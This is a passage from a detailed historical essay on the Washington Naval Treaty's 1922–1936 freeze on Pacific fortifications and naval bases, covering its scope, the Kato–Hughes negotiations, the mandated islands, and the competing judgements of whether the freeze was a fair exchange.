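# The Washington Naval Treaty's Freeze on Pacific Fortifications, 1922 to 1936

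## What the three powers froze and what they left free

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. Most of the treaty concerns ships, but in Article XIX the United States, the British Empire and Japan promised to leave the fortifications and naval bases on many of their Pacific islands as they stood on the day of signature. The promise took legal effect on 17 August 1923, when the five governments completed ratification, and lapsed with the rest of the treaty on 31 December 1936. Since the 1920s, some people have regarded it as a fair exchange, others as a gift to Japan, and others as a clause that changed little.

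### The building race and the conference

The treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. For ships built after 1922, it legally defined these as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. In 1921 three navies were competing to build such ships. Sir John Salmond, the judge who represented New Zealand at the conference, reported home in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922) that fifteen American capital ships were under construction, on which Washington had already spent 332 million dollars, and that Japan was building or ready to build fourteen. Britain was preparing four more, each of nearly 50,000 tons and costing about £10 million. New ships began to go out of date as soon as a rival laid down better ones, so the spending had no obvious end. For this reason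 Salmond thought the treaty's main significance was financial, and he said bluntly that it was not an agreement to keep the peace.

The American government invited eight other powers to Washington, and the conference sat from 12 November 1921 until the day the treaty was signed. At the first public session Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, proposed a detailed plan for scrapping ships, and the negotiators kept its main features. The United States gave up thirty capital ships, built or under construction, the British Empire twenty and Japan eighteen. In the long run the United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy were allowed 175,000 tons each and took no part in Article XIX. According to Salmond, the negotiators based the proportions on a rough estimate of the fleets' existing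 strength. A ratio based on need would have favoured Britain, and one based on wealth the United States.

The relative strength of two fleets in a particular sea depends on their access to naval bases as well as their ratio of tonnage. A naval base is a harbour with docks, fuel, stores and repair shops. Warships need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and a battleship with a damaged hull needs a dry dock, a basin that workers can empty of water. Fortifications are the structures and guns that defend a place against attack.

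American experience in the Philippines shows why a distant fleet needed both. *Naval Bases in the Philippines*, from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, recounts how American officers argued from 1898 to 1909 over whether to put the main base at Subic Bay or at Cavite, on Manila Bay. Either site would need enough guns to hold out until the battle fleet arrived from the Atlantic. Cavite had no dock for the larger battleships, and its water was too shallow for a floating one, so the navy towed a 500-foot floating dry dock from Maryland to Subic Bay, a voyage of more than six months. President Theodore Roosevelt eventually lost patience with the argument and put the main Pacific base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. So in 1922 the United States had modest repair yards in the Philippines, one large floating dock, and strong forts at the mouth of Manila Bay, but no base there that could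 support its whole battle fleet.

At a meeting of American officials in 1936, Admiral William Standley observed that fortifications are of very little value without a base, according to *Memorandum of Conversation* by Pell, the State Department's note-taker. A base also needs fortifications, since it may otherwise fall before the fleet reaches it. Article XIX covered both. Salmond explained that it was meant to keep any of the three powers from reducing its "effective distance" from the others by building. Guam lies about 1,500 miles south of Tokyo. With docks, fuel and guns there, an American fleet could fight near Japan and repair its damage at Guam instead of having to go back to Hawaii. Japan had asked for a freeze as one of its conditions for accepting the lower ratio.

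Article XIX was a limited case of what can be called "agreed vulnerability," in which rivals each promise to leave something of value open to attack. It stopped the powers from adding protection but did not make them remove any, and it left outposts exposed, not homelands.

### Which islands

The treaty fills twenty pages of *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), and Article XIX takes up less than one. The official British print, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), has the same wording. The article's geographic terms are as follows.

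| Power | Frozen | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pacific island possessions, present and future, including the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians | Hawaii; islands adjacent to the coasts of the United States, Alaska (the Aleutians excepted) and the Panama Canal Zone |
| British Empire | Hong Kong; Pacific island possessions, present and future, east of 110° east | Islands adjacent to Canada; Australia and its territories; New Zealand; everything west of the line, including Singapore |
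| Japan | The Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Loochoos (Ryukyus), Formosa (Taiwan), the Pescadores; any Pacific island acquired later | The home islands; any other existing territory not on the list |

The treaty set a general rule with exceptions for the United States and the British Empire, but for Japan it listed the restricted islands by name. An American island that nobody had thought about was therefore frozen unless an exception covered it, while an overlooked Japanese island was free. Japan's home islands and the southern half of Sakhalin, which Japan also held, were free because they were not on the list.

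The article does not name Guam or the Philippines, the two American possessions that everyone had in mind. On 30 January, a week before the signing, the press report *Arms Conference* still expected the article to list them. The general wording that replaced the names also covered places such as Wake Island and American Samoa.

Exact wording mattered for Japan because the meaning of "Japan proper" was uncertain. In January Hughes had been discussing a separate pact, the Four-Power Treaty, in which the United States, the British Empire, Japan and France agreed to confer over disputes about their Pacific islands. The Japanese wanted "Japan proper" left out of it. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Shidehara* (1922) records that Admiral Baron Kato Tomosaburo, the head of the Japanese delegation, had mentioned an opinion in Japan that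 the Bonins were part of Japan proper. Hughes pressed for definite wording to remove the uncertainty. That conversation was not about fortifications, but an Article XIX that exempted "Japan proper" would have raised the same doubt about the Bonins, which lie between Tokyo and Guam.

The treaty exempted Australia and "its Territories" from the freeze, but its exemption for New Zealand did not mention territories. Salmond therefore told his government that the freeze covered the Cook Islands and Western Samoa, which New Zealand ruled.

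The line at 110° east mattered more than any of this, because it left Britain free to build a first-class fleet base at Singapore. The meridian runs through the South China Sea and the western end of Borneo. Singapore, at just under 104°, lies some 400 miles west of it. Hong Kong, at about 114°, lies east of it, but the article also had to name Hong Kong because much of the colony is on the mainland and is not an "insular possession". *Powers and the Pacific* (1936), an editorial in New Zealand's *Ashburton Guardian*, described Singapore as expressly excluded. The line did exclude Singapore, but the text never mentions it.

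Each power therefore kept at least one place where it could build without limit: the United States had Hawaii, Britain had Singapore and Australia, and Japan had its home islands. The freeze applied to their possessions in between.

### Three prohibitions and a permission

The baseline was the status quo at the time of signing, 6 February 1922, although the treaty did not come into force for another eighteen months. The article then spells out what keeping the status quo implies:

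- no new fortifications or naval bases in the listed territories;
- no measures to increase the existing naval facilities for repairing and maintaining naval forces;
- no increase in the coast defences.

Against these stands one permission. The parties could carry out "such repair and replacement of worn-out weapons and equipment as is customary" in peacetime.

Within a month of the signing, the Japanese consul-general in Sydney published an official cable announcing that Japan was stopping its fortification work on the Bonins and Oshima at once but keeping its existing fortifications and naval bases on Formosa and in the Pescadores. The New Zealand newspaper The Press carried the cable in *Pacific Fortifications* (1922). Because the treaty froze fortifications rather than banning them, unfinished work had to stop but finished work could stay, which favored a power that had built early over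 one that had put off the expense.

All three prohibitions apply to fixed installations, namely works, yards and shore guns. The article does not limit troops, aircraft or visits by warships. The treaty's tonnage limits do not restrict the supply and repair ships that follow a fleet either, because Article XI exempts vessels on fleet duties that are not built or taken over as fighting ships. A navy could therefore send as many tankers and repair ships as it could afford to an anchorage in the frozen zone, so long as it did not build a base there.

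### The wording applied to cases

*A larger dock at Hong Kong.* This is the easiest case. The second prohibition barred the Royal Navy from lengthening a dock in its Hong Kong yard to take bigger warships, because that would have increased an existing naval repair facility. The American navy applied the rule strictly to its own yards. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Philippine yards could not add a new tool without scrapping an old one. A private company's dock for merchant ships is a less clear case. The prohibition covers "naval facilities", and a commercial dock is not one on its face, although a cruiser could use it in an emergency.

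Suppose the barrel of a coast gun wears out on Corregidor, the fortified island at the mouth of Manila Bay, and the army wants to install a modern gun with a longer range. The treaty permits replacement and does not require the new weapon to be identical to the old one. But the third prohibition bars any increase in the coast defences, and a longer-range gun looks like an increase even if the number of guns stays the same. The most likely reading allows an equivalent gun and forbids a much better one, with no clear boundary between them.

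There is some evidence that American officers took the strict view of guns as well. In 1936 the British proposed renewing the article with an amendment allowing "modernization" of existing fortifications. According to Pell's memorandum, Standley asked whether that would let the United States send its guns to the Philippines. The question makes little sense unless he believed that the existing text prevented it, but it is only one admiral's question at a meeting, not a legal ruling. The Americans also did not treat every defensive work as forbidden, since they kept building anti-aircraft positions and tunnels in the Manila Bay forts after 1922.

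*Dredging at Guam.* The article has no rule about dredging. Clearing silt to keep a channel at its 1922 depth is ordinary upkeep. Deepening the harbour for battleships is harder to classify, because a deeper harbour is neither a fortification nor, by itself, a repair facility. But depth determines what repair facilities a harbour can hold, as Cavite's lack of a floating dock shows. Dredging followed by fuel tanks and workshops would have amounted to a new naval base. Dredging for merchant steamers would have been defensible, even though it would have made the harbour just as deep.

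In the winter of 1926–27, with China in turmoil, the British decided to build an aerodrome on the mainland part of Hong Kong. The Hong Kong Government argued in a despatch that the aerodrome was mainly for commercial and police use and that the colony therefore had complete freedom of action. The governor added in the same despatch that the Royal Air Force would be able to use it.

London's account was quite different. In a telegram of 2 February, the Foreign Office (1927) instructed the ambassadors in Tokyo and Washington to explain that Britain was buying the land to guard against a possible attack on Hong Kong. The British government considered this no infringement and was informing the other parties only to avoid misunderstanding. The telegram contains no legal argument for that opinion. The opinion is also hard to reconcile with the governor's, since a field built to defend the colony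 from attack is at least similar to a coast defence.

Neither of the other governments had much reason to object. Japan was planning to station an air wing in southern Formosa, and the telegram suggested that the ambassador could mention the air base there if the Japanese complained. The governor's despatch also quotes a British attaché in Tokyo, who had heard from his American colleague that legal authorities in Washington saw no breach in the Formosa plan. This is hearsay at two removes, but it is consistent with the American government's later reply to the British notice, which said only that it had taken due note. By August the American consul in Hong Kong was reporting on a large civil aerodrome for the air routes to Australia, China and the Philippines. The British Embassy (1927) learned of his report from an American newspaper.

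The airfield case suggests that the parties settled doubtful points through practice, and were lenient where two of them wanted the same thing. The outcome also left aviation largely outside the freeze, at a time when aircraft were becoming a serious threat to ships and forts.

### No inventory and no inspection

The treaty regulates ships in detail. It lists every capital ship that each power could keep (eighteen American, twenty-two British and ten Japanese), with its tonnage. It prescribes how to put a condemned ship out of use, down to the removal of its guns, range-finders, ammunition, wireless sets and conning tower. In the first round of scrapping, a power had six months to do that work and eighteen to finish scrapping the ship. Whenever a power replaced a capital ship or carrier, it had to tell the others the date it laid the keel and the new ship's length, beam, draught and displacement.

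Article XIX has no table recording the guns, magazines, docks or fuel tanks that existed on any island on 6 February 1922. No clause required a government to notify the others of work in the frozen zone, so Britain's message about the Hong Kong aerodrome was a courtesy. The treaty's chapter of definitions covers capital ships, aircraft carriers and standard displacement, but not fortifications, naval bases or coast defences.

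The treaty also did not provide for inspection of islands or ships. This mattered less for ships, because a battleship takes years to build and then has to go to sea, while a battery on a remote island is easier to miss. In practice, each government held the only full account of its own baseline, so even an outsider who saw a new-looking gun on an island in 1928 would have had no agreed record to show whether it was an addition, a permitted replacement or a gun that had been there all along.

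### Review, war and exit

Articles XXI to XXIII applied to the whole treaty, and so to the freeze.

Under Article XXI, a party that believed a change in circumstances had materially affected its naval security could call the others to a conference, but any amendment required mutual agreement. The United States also had to arrange a conference on technical and scientific developments as soon as possible after August 1931, when the treaty would have been in force for eight years.

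Under Article XXII, a party at war could give notice and suspend its treaty obligations until the fighting ended if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. The remaining parties would then consult, and if they failed to agree, any of them could suspend their obligations too. A party could suspend every obligation, including the Article XIX freeze on fortifications, except the bans on rearming ships marked for scrap and on seizing warships under construction for other countries. Salmond presumed that the article covered a war between two of the parties as well as a war with an outsider.

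The freeze applied only in peacetime. The United States could lawfully have begun to fortify Guam on the first day of a Pacific war. But docks and heavy batteries take years to build, so the freeze still fixed what each side would have in place when the fighting started.

Under Article XXIII, the treaty would remain in force until at least 31 December 1936. A party that wanted it to end on that date had to give notice two years ahead; otherwise the treaty would continue until two years after a party gave notice. Formal notice from one party, called a denunciation, would end the treaty for all five powers. Japan gave it in December 1934. No party could withdraw from Article XIX alone. To fortify Manila, the United States would have had to release Japan from the limits on battleships, and Japan could have escaped those limits only by freeing the United States to fortify Guam and Manila. This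 link made each promise harder to abandon, but it also allowed a quarrel over ships to end the freeze on fortifications.

### The mandated islands

Japan's list did not include the islands that later drew the most suspicion: the Marshalls, the Carolines and the Marianas (except Guam). *The Administration of Japan's Pacific Mandate* (Heneman, 1931) describes them as more than 1,400 islets, reefs and atolls with a combined land area of only about 800 square miles. They stretch across the ocean between Hawaii and the Philippines, close to the steamer routes. A Japanese squadron took them from Germany in October 1914. After the war Japan received them as a mandate, a territory that a state governs on behalf of the League of Nations without owning it. The League's Council confirmed the terms on 17 December 1920.

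Article XIX did not cover the islands Japan held under mandate. Its list does not name them, and the provision for islands that Japan "may hereafter acquire" did not apply because Japan already held them in 1922. The same governments did name them in another document of the same day, so the omission was not a slip in wording. The State Department's *Treaty Series No. 670* (1922), a supplement to the Four-Power Treaty, expressly includes "the islands under the mandate of Japan". On Salmond's reading, the broad British formula in Article XIX did cover Western Samoa, which New Zealand held under mandate, so both the treaty's prohibition and the mandate's applied there, while only the mandate's applied in the Carolines.

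The mandate was stricter than the treaty because its Article 4 forbade any military or naval base and any fortification. Japan could lawfully keep and repair a battery that had stood on Formosa in 1922, but it could have none on Saipan, in the Marianas. Japan also had to report yearly to the League's Council on how it was carrying out its obligations under the mandate, and the League's Permanent Mandates Commission examined these reports. The islands listed in the treaty were subject to no comparable reporting or review. If another League member disputed Japan's conduct under the mandate and negotiation failed, the case was to go to the Permanent Court of International Justice.

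The United States had not joined the League and could claim none of these rights. It obtained some of them through a separate convention, the *Treaty Between the United States and Japan* (1922), signed on 11 February, five days after the naval treaty. Washington accepted Japan's administration of the islands and in return received the benefit of Articles 3, 4 and 5 of the mandate, which included the ban on bases, and a duplicate of each yearly report. No later change to the mandate could weaken these rights without American consent. The convention did not extend the mandate's Article 7, which provided for the Court, so Washington had a treaty right to protest to Tokyo if it suspected a hidden base in the Marshalls, but it could not take the case to a tribunal.

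The two regimes also differed in duration. Japan was free to fortify the Bonins from January 1937, but the ban on bases in the Marshalls, Carolines and Marianas had no expiry date. Contemporaries sometimes confused the two regimes. In July 1937 a British member of Parliament, Geoffrey Mander, asked about fortification on the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Loochoos "and others under mandate by Japan". Viscount Cranborne's written reply, in Hansard (1937), stated that the three named were Japanese possessions, not mandated territory, and that Article XIX had lapsed with the treaty.

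## The case that the freeze was a fair exchange

The men who negotiated Article XIX treated it as half of a trade. Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, which its naval experts considered too small. In return, the United States and Britain gave up the right to build the bases that would have let their larger fleets operate close to Japan. Defenders of the bargain argue that neither concession makes sense without the other, and that calling the freeze a gift to Japan ignores the limit Japan accepted on its fleet.

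### Sixty per cent or seventy

Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage in capital ships and Hughes offered 60. Both navies had concluded that this gap was roughly the difference between winning and losing a war in the western Pacific. According to Zimm's *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*, some Japanese strategists assumed that an approaching fleet had to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 43 per cent larger than the Japanese at 10:7, slightly below that threshold, and 67 per cent larger at 10:6, above it.

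American planners reached a similar threshold by different reasoning. They assumed that a fleet lost a tenth of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it operated from its main base, and therefore about 30 per cent when it fought in the western Pacific. An American fleet with a strength of ten would be reduced to seven there, which would equal a Japanese fleet of seven but keep a small lead over a Japanese fleet of six.

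Each side also maintained that its own figure described the fleets as they already stood. They could not settle this by counting, because the result depended on the method used. *Japan's Pacific Policy* (Kawakami, 1922), by a Japanese journalist who covered the conference for American newspapers, reprinted a table from the Tokyo press that measured existing strength in six ways. Japan's strength ranged from 61 to 83 per cent of America's, with the lowest figure counting unfinished ships and leaving out the oldest ones. The Japanese experts thought 73 per cent, which counted all capital ships then in existence, was the most logical figure, but they settled on 70, the average of the six.

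Kato, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, had reasons to settle for less. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that Japan's naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of national spending. Kato had championed this naval expansion but had come to believe that Japan could not afford it. He held that avoiding war with America through diplomacy was the essence of national defence. According to Kawakami, the Japanese in Washington knew that Kato personally favoured accepting Hughes's plan as it stood, but his experts and much of the public at home did not.

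### What Kato asked for

According to the minutes of the talks, Kato tried to solve this by suggesting a halt to Pacific fortification. He first raised the idea on 1 December 1921, in a private talk with Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, and explained himself to Balfour and Hughes together the next day. Eugene Dooman, a State Department official, read parts of the minutes aloud at the American meeting of 1936, and Pell copied them into his memorandum.

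Kato told them that he still believed Japan was entitled to 70 per cent, but that he saw no use in a technical argument. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap the new battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished. Kato replied that it had steamed 500 miles under its own power and had gone into commission two days earlier. Japanese engineers had designed the ship, and Kawakami described it as the product of a heroic sacrifice by taxpayers. Kato asked how he could justify himself to his own people if he gave way on both the ratio and the ship.

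He said that news of fortification on the American islands had always caused alarm in Japan, so a promise to stop would help him. He asked the United States not to increase its fortifications or naval bases at Guam, in the Philippines or in Hawaii. In return, Japan would not increase its own on Formosa, the Pescadores and Oshima. He warned that even then he would have considerable difficulty accepting 60 per cent.

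When Kato first set out the idea of a freeze in full, he asked that it include Hawaii. Observers at the time missed this request, and Kawakami supposed that Kato had known the American position too well to raise the subject.

Hughes would not grant the freeze as a separate favour. He replied that the United States had already made large concessions in its plan for scrapping ships and could not keep making more. He might consider a freeze if Japan also accepted the naval plan and the Four-Power Treaty, and if every party to that treaty accepted the same limits.

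*Images in Perspective* (Graffagna, 1984), an undergraduate thesis that draws on the conference records and Japan's English-language press, describes Tokyo's side of the exchange. Charles Warren, the American ambassador, reported that Foreign Minister Uchida cared much more about fortifications in the Philippines and Guam than about one battleship more or less. Uchida also agreed that the political side of his government would accept the 60 per cent ratio in return for a freeze there. On 10 December, Kato received instructions to propose a freeze on islands distant from the homelands, exclude Japan proper, and exempt Hawaii only if the Americans strongly opposed including it. That day he accepted 60 per cent in exchange for the freeze and insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*.

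The delegates met for three more days to settle the fate of the *Mutsu*. Japan kept the ship and agreed to scrap the older *Settsu*, while the United States finished two more of its newest battleships and scrapped two old ones. Britain gained the right to build two. Japan's immediate tonnage rose from 299,700 to 313,300 and the American figure from 500,650 to 525,850, so Japan's tonnage fell from 59.9 to 59.6 per cent of the American total. Keeping the *Mutsu* helped Kato at home but did nothing to close the gap with the American fleet. If Japan received anything of military value for accepting the lower ratio, it was the freeze. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) also treats Article XIX as Japan's compensation for the ratio.

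On 15 December Hughes announced the ratio and the freeze together.

### Hughes's plan for notice and exit

Hughes initially warned Kato, on 1 December, that the American people would probably refuse to "fetter themselves" over fortifying their own possessions. He distinguished between a naval base, which might count as offensive, and purely defensive fortifications.

This distinction has some merit. Guns at the mouth of Manila Bay could not reach Japan, but docks and fuel in the bay could keep a battle fleet within reach of it. The same guns would also protect the docks, however, so a government that had finished the defensive works would already have a safe harbour and would need only to add the docks and fuel. Article XIX avoided this problem by freezing both kinds of construction.

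Hughes then outlined a plan, which he described as a purely personal idea that he had not yet shown to his colleagues or the President. If either the United States or Japan wanted to fortify in the Pacific, it would notify the other, which could then terminate the whole naval agreement. For example, he said, if the American public insisted on fortifying Guam, Japan could denounce the treaty and build as many ships as it liked.

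One advantage of the plan was that neither country would have had to renounce a right over its own territory, a concession Hughes expected to draw objections at home. Another was that it required notice of new works, which Article XIX did not.

For Japan, though, the remedy was poor. Kawakami pointed out that Japanese and Korean ores yielded only about 160,000 tons of pig iron, while Japan's industry used some 1.3 million tons of iron and steel. When the United States stopped exporting steel in 1917, Japanese yards had to halt work on almost all of the 300,000 tons of merchant shipping they were building. Under Hughes's plan, the Americans could have fortified Guam and then outbuilt Japan if it left the treaty. The right to restart an arms race was worth little to Japan because it expected to lose one. A firm freeze protected Japan without requiring it to build anything.

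A party could leave the treaty's limits on ships and fortifications only by leaving both. This kept Hughes's link between the two, but in a weaker form, because no party could leave before the end of 1936.

### The quarrel over Japan's islands

The announcement of 15 December exempted "Japan proper", and this nearly undid the bargain. Kawakami thought Kato had readily agreed to count the Bonins and Amami-Oshima as outside Japan proper, and so covered by the freeze. Kato's government disagreed, because the city government of Tokyo administered the Bonins and ministers did not want foreigners deciding which islands belonged to Japan proper.

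To settle the matter, Balfour proposed on Britain's behalf to freeze all fortifications between the equator and 30° north, and between 110° east and the 180th meridian. This area included the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, Formosa, Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii, Midway, the Aleutians or New Guinea. In a telegram of 14 January 1922, quoted by Graffagna, the Japanese government complained that the proposal was obviously unfair and predicted that accepting it would inflame feeling against America and Britain.

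The complaint had some force. By Kawakami's figures, Hawaii is about 2,100 nautical miles from San Francisco and the Bonins are only 500 from Japan, yet the Americans could keep fortifying Hawaii while Japan had to leave the Bonins as they were. Some of the resistance had less to do with defence. The Japanese army feared that the British proposal would block expansion to the south, and it persuaded the foreign minister. Kato had meanwhile offered to cover the disputed islands in a separate declaration. Kawakami considered this a quibble, because a declaration would bind Japan just as firmly as a treaty article, and he attributed the delay to national dignity.

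Kato ended the quarrel by threatening that he and the whole delegation would resign if Tokyo did not compromise. He persuaded the army's leaders, and the cabinet gave way on condition that the delegates make clear the islands were part of Japan proper. Article XIX therefore lists the Japanese islands separately. The Americans put the Aleutians under the freeze. The Aleutians reach across the North Pacific towards the Kuriles, which were on Japan's list, so neither country could add fortifications at its end of the northern route between them. By 30 January newspapers were reporting Japan's approval.

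Several Japanese newspapers said that their country had lost. The *Tokyo Asahi* complained that the agreement restricted Japanese fortifications rather than Pacific ones, and the *Hochi* called it a "humiliating concession". Lieutenant Commander Ishimaru argued that the treaty gave America and Britain fleets fit for attack and left Japan without one fit for defence. American officers made the opposite complaint. These complaints are evidence against the idea that Japan's success was obvious to everyone in 1922, though they do not prove that the terms were fair.

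### What distance did to a fleet

A fleet's "effective distance", as New Zealand's delegate called it, depends on the last harbour where the fleet can dock, refuel and make repairs. The American fleet's effective distance from Japan was about 3,400 nautical miles, measured from Hawaii, and a full base at Guam would have cut it to 1,360.

The American planners' rule of thumb gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. They attributed the loss of a tenth per 1,000 miles to missed maintenance, weed and barnacles on the hull, falling morale and enemy attacks on the way. Zimm notes that they never specified whether to take each tenth from the original strength or from what remained, although usage at the time seems to have favoured the original strength. If *S* is the starting strength and *d* the distance in thousands of nautical miles, the two versions are:

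- flat loss: *S* × (1 − 0.1*d*)
- compounding loss: *S* × 0.9^*d*

The voyage that mattered most to the Americans was from Hawaii to relieve Manila. The shortest route over the globe is about 4,600 nautical miles, but ships have to steer around or between the Philippine islands to reach Manila Bay, so 4,800 is a reasonable figure. If the treaty fleet of 525,000 tons lost 10 percent of its original fighting value every 1,000 miles, it would arrive with the fighting value of 273,000 tons (525,000 × 0.52). If it lost 10 percent of its remaining value every 1,000 miles, it would arrive with the value of about 317,000 tons (525,000 × 0.603). Japan's full allowance was 315,000 tons, which is more than the first figure and about equal to the second.

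The table applies the same rule to other voyages. The distances from Japan to Guam and the Philippines come from Kawakami, and the others are approximate.

| Voyage | Nautical miles | Tonnage at the start | Left after flat loss | Left after compounding loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fleet, Hawaii to Manila | 4,800 | 525,000 | 273,000 | 317,000 |
| American fleet, Hawaii to Japan | 3,400 | 525,000 | 347,000 | 367,000 |
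| American fleet, Guam to Japan, if Guam had a full base | 1,360 | 525,000 | 454,000 | 455,000 |
| Japanese fleet, Japan to the Philippines | 1,318 | 315,000 | 273,000 | 274,000 |
| Japanese fleet, Japan to Hawaii | 3,400 | 315,000 | 208,000 | 220,000 |

The freeze spared Japan an American base at Guam, which would have raised the American lead in Japanese waters from between 10 and 17 per cent to about 44 per cent. The Americans were safe at Hawaii either way, because a Japanese fleet fighting there would have had well under half the strength of the American fleet. With Guam undeveloped, each navy was strong near home and either weak or barely superior near the other's home, which is what defenders of the bargain mean by a fair exchange.

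Comparing 273,000 or 317,000 American tons with 315,000 Japanese tons off Manila assumes that Japan's fleet loses no strength by fighting some 1,300 miles from home. If Japan's tonnage is also reduced for distance, the flat version makes the fleets equal and the compounding version puts the Americans about 16 per cent ahead. Japan's reduction would have been smaller, however, because the freeze let it keep its existing bases on Formosa and in the Pescadores, much closer to Manila. The calculation therefore supports rough equality off Manila, but cannot show who would have won.

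A fleet's fighting power also depends on more than its tonnage. The US Naval War College rated ships by their armour, rate of fire and chance of hitting at each range, and its results could differ greatly from the treaty's ratios. The treaty treated the American and British fleets as equals, but Captain Joseph Reeves, who headed the college's tactics department in the 1920s, calculated that the British had three to six times the American fighting strength at ranges of 24,000 to 30,000 yards.

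The calculation also assumes that the whole American battle fleet would be in the Pacific, but in December 1941 only eight of the navy's seventeen battleships were at Pearl Harbor. The rule concerns fleets sent to stay and fight, so it has little bearing on a raid like the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that month, in which carriers struck once and withdrew.

Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. American officers who war-gamed a direct advance to the Philippines generally found that it could end in disaster. Time magazine reported a cruder rule, that a fleet could operate safely within 2,500 miles of its base. Manila is nearly twice that far from Hawaii.

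### Why exposure might calm both sides

An American base at Guam or Manila would have worried Japan even if Washington never meant to use it, because Japan could not have known that. Japan would have had to plan for a fleet that could appear off its coast at short notice and stay there. Without the base, the Americans would first have had to build or capture one, which would have taken time, and Japan would probably have seen it happening. Japan therefore had less reason to match every American ship or to strike first in a crisis.

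Some Japanese writers expected the effect to go further. Kawakami quoted an essay from the military monthly *Dai Nippon*, whose author predicted that if America dropped its plans for Guam and the Philippines, Japan would willingly return its mandated islands to the League of Nations. Japan never did so, and the essayist had no authority to commit the government. But the essay shows that some Japanese closely linked their country's hold on the islands to the American bases.

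The bargain also gave each side something to lose. On 14 December 1921, the day before Hughes's announcement, the New Zealand Herald editorial *Strategy in the Pacific* observed that Japan would in some measure "give hostages" to fortune by accepting the ratio. It added that it would be strange if Japan did not ask the United States to do the same, perhaps through a freeze on fortifications. Japan accepted a fleet too small to win a long war of shipbuilding, while the United States left Guam and the Philippines exposed to Japanese threats if relations broke down.

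The United States also gained in other ways. The Four-Power Treaty ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance, which Washington had objected to. In the Nine-Power Treaty, Japan and seven other governments promised not to expand their existing privileges in China. According to 1914-1918-online, the naval and Four-Power treaties together greatly reduced the likelihood of war between the great powers in the region. The American concession was partly hypothetical, since Hughes doubted that Congress would ever pay for the bases.

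The weak point in this argument is that leaving the Philippines exposed reassured Japan but also made the islands easier to take. As Graffagna explains, Japan could easily conquer weakly fortified islands, while the United States could use strongly fortified ones as a base for attacking Japan. Leaving the islands exposed was a sensible risk if Japan's leaders feared an American attack more than they wanted American territory.

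In 1921 the evidence on that point was fairly good. Kato wanted to avoid a war, the navy was consuming almost a third of the budget, and Uchida cared more about Guam than about a battleship. But the army was already talking of southward expansion, which was a warning, and nothing in the treaty could keep men like Kato in office. Opinion of the bargain later changed with Japan's conduct. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Ernest May recalls that commentators in the 1920s cited the conference as proof that bold risks could advance disarmament. In the 1930s, as conflict returned to Asia, more of them saw it as wishful thinking.

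## The case that the freeze gave Japan the western Pacific

Many American naval officers had criticized the freeze harshly long before Japan's conduct turned opinion against it in the 1930s. They argued that a fleet larger than Japan's was useful in Asia only if it could get there and stay there, and that the United States had signed away the bases that would have made this possible. In their view, the 5:5:3 ratio described the navies' relative strength in their home waters but was almost meaningless as a measure of strength around Manila.

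### Gardiner's "Naval View"

William Howard Gardiner, a civilian, published one of the earliest full statements of the case in the Atlantic Monthly in April 1922. The magazine's contents list on MagaWiki (1922) gives the original title as "A Naval View of the Conference – Fleet and Base Limitations". Time's *Army Navy White House to War* later profiled him as president of the Navy League, a private body that spent about $30,000 a year campaigning for a bigger navy, and noted that he had never served in the navy. He was an advocate with a reputation for knowing the subject.

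Gardiner begins with geography in *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), available from Teaching American History. A fleet could steam the 3,300 miles from Hawaii to Guam if it was sure of finding fuel there, but it could not reach the Philippines without refuelling on the way. An American fleet at Guam would cover the approaches to the Philippines and could cut Japan off from its mandated islands to the south.

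He thought Guam could do without a finished base in peacetime if it had naval stores and enough defences to keep off a battle fleet. The American fleet could then go there when war broke out, refuel, cut the supply line of any Japanese force in the Philippines, and build docks while the war went on. So the opportunity he thought Hughes had given up was fairly modest, much less than a second Pearl Harbor.

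Without those defences, Gardiner expected Japan to take Guam and most of the Philippines within about a fortnight. The American fleet, however many ships it had, would be powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii. He estimated that the United States would need about three years to fight its way back to a base in the Far East. He judged that the treaty amounted to "virtually complete disarmament by the United States in the Far East", while leaving Japan fully armed there.

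Gardiner also believed that Japan had planned this from the start, and that the quarrel over 60 or 70 per cent was a "cloud of dust" to hide the real objective. The diplomatic records only partly support him. Uchida did care most about the bases, but Kato's experts really wanted 70 per cent, and in the private talks Kato sounds more like a delegate with little room to bargain than one staging a diversion.

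Gardiner objected that the outcome now depended on Japan's choice, because no other power could use force in the region. He did not predict that war was certain, and he allowed that Japan's new freedom might lead it to adopt a new policy, especially with the encouragement of the treaties on China and the Pacific islands.

### What the officers said

The navy's General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the Secretary of the Navy, had opposed any limit on fortifications before the conference agreed to one. According to Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991), the board considered the Philippines, Guam, Hawaii and the Panama Canal vital for supplying the battle fleet on its way to the western Pacific. It also warned that only the American navy checked Japanese sea power in the Pacific.

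The board wanted a fleet twice the size of Japan's, but its own building plan set ceilings of 1,000,000 tons for the United States and 600,000 for Japan. Hughes proposed the same five-to-three ratio at about half the tonnage. The diplomats therefore overruled the board on the number of ships and on bases, but hardly on the ratio. In 1927, before another naval conference at Geneva, the board was worried again by reports that Japan might ask to extend the freeze to Hawaii, and perhaps to Panama. It thought Britain might help resist this because Britain had Singapore to protect.

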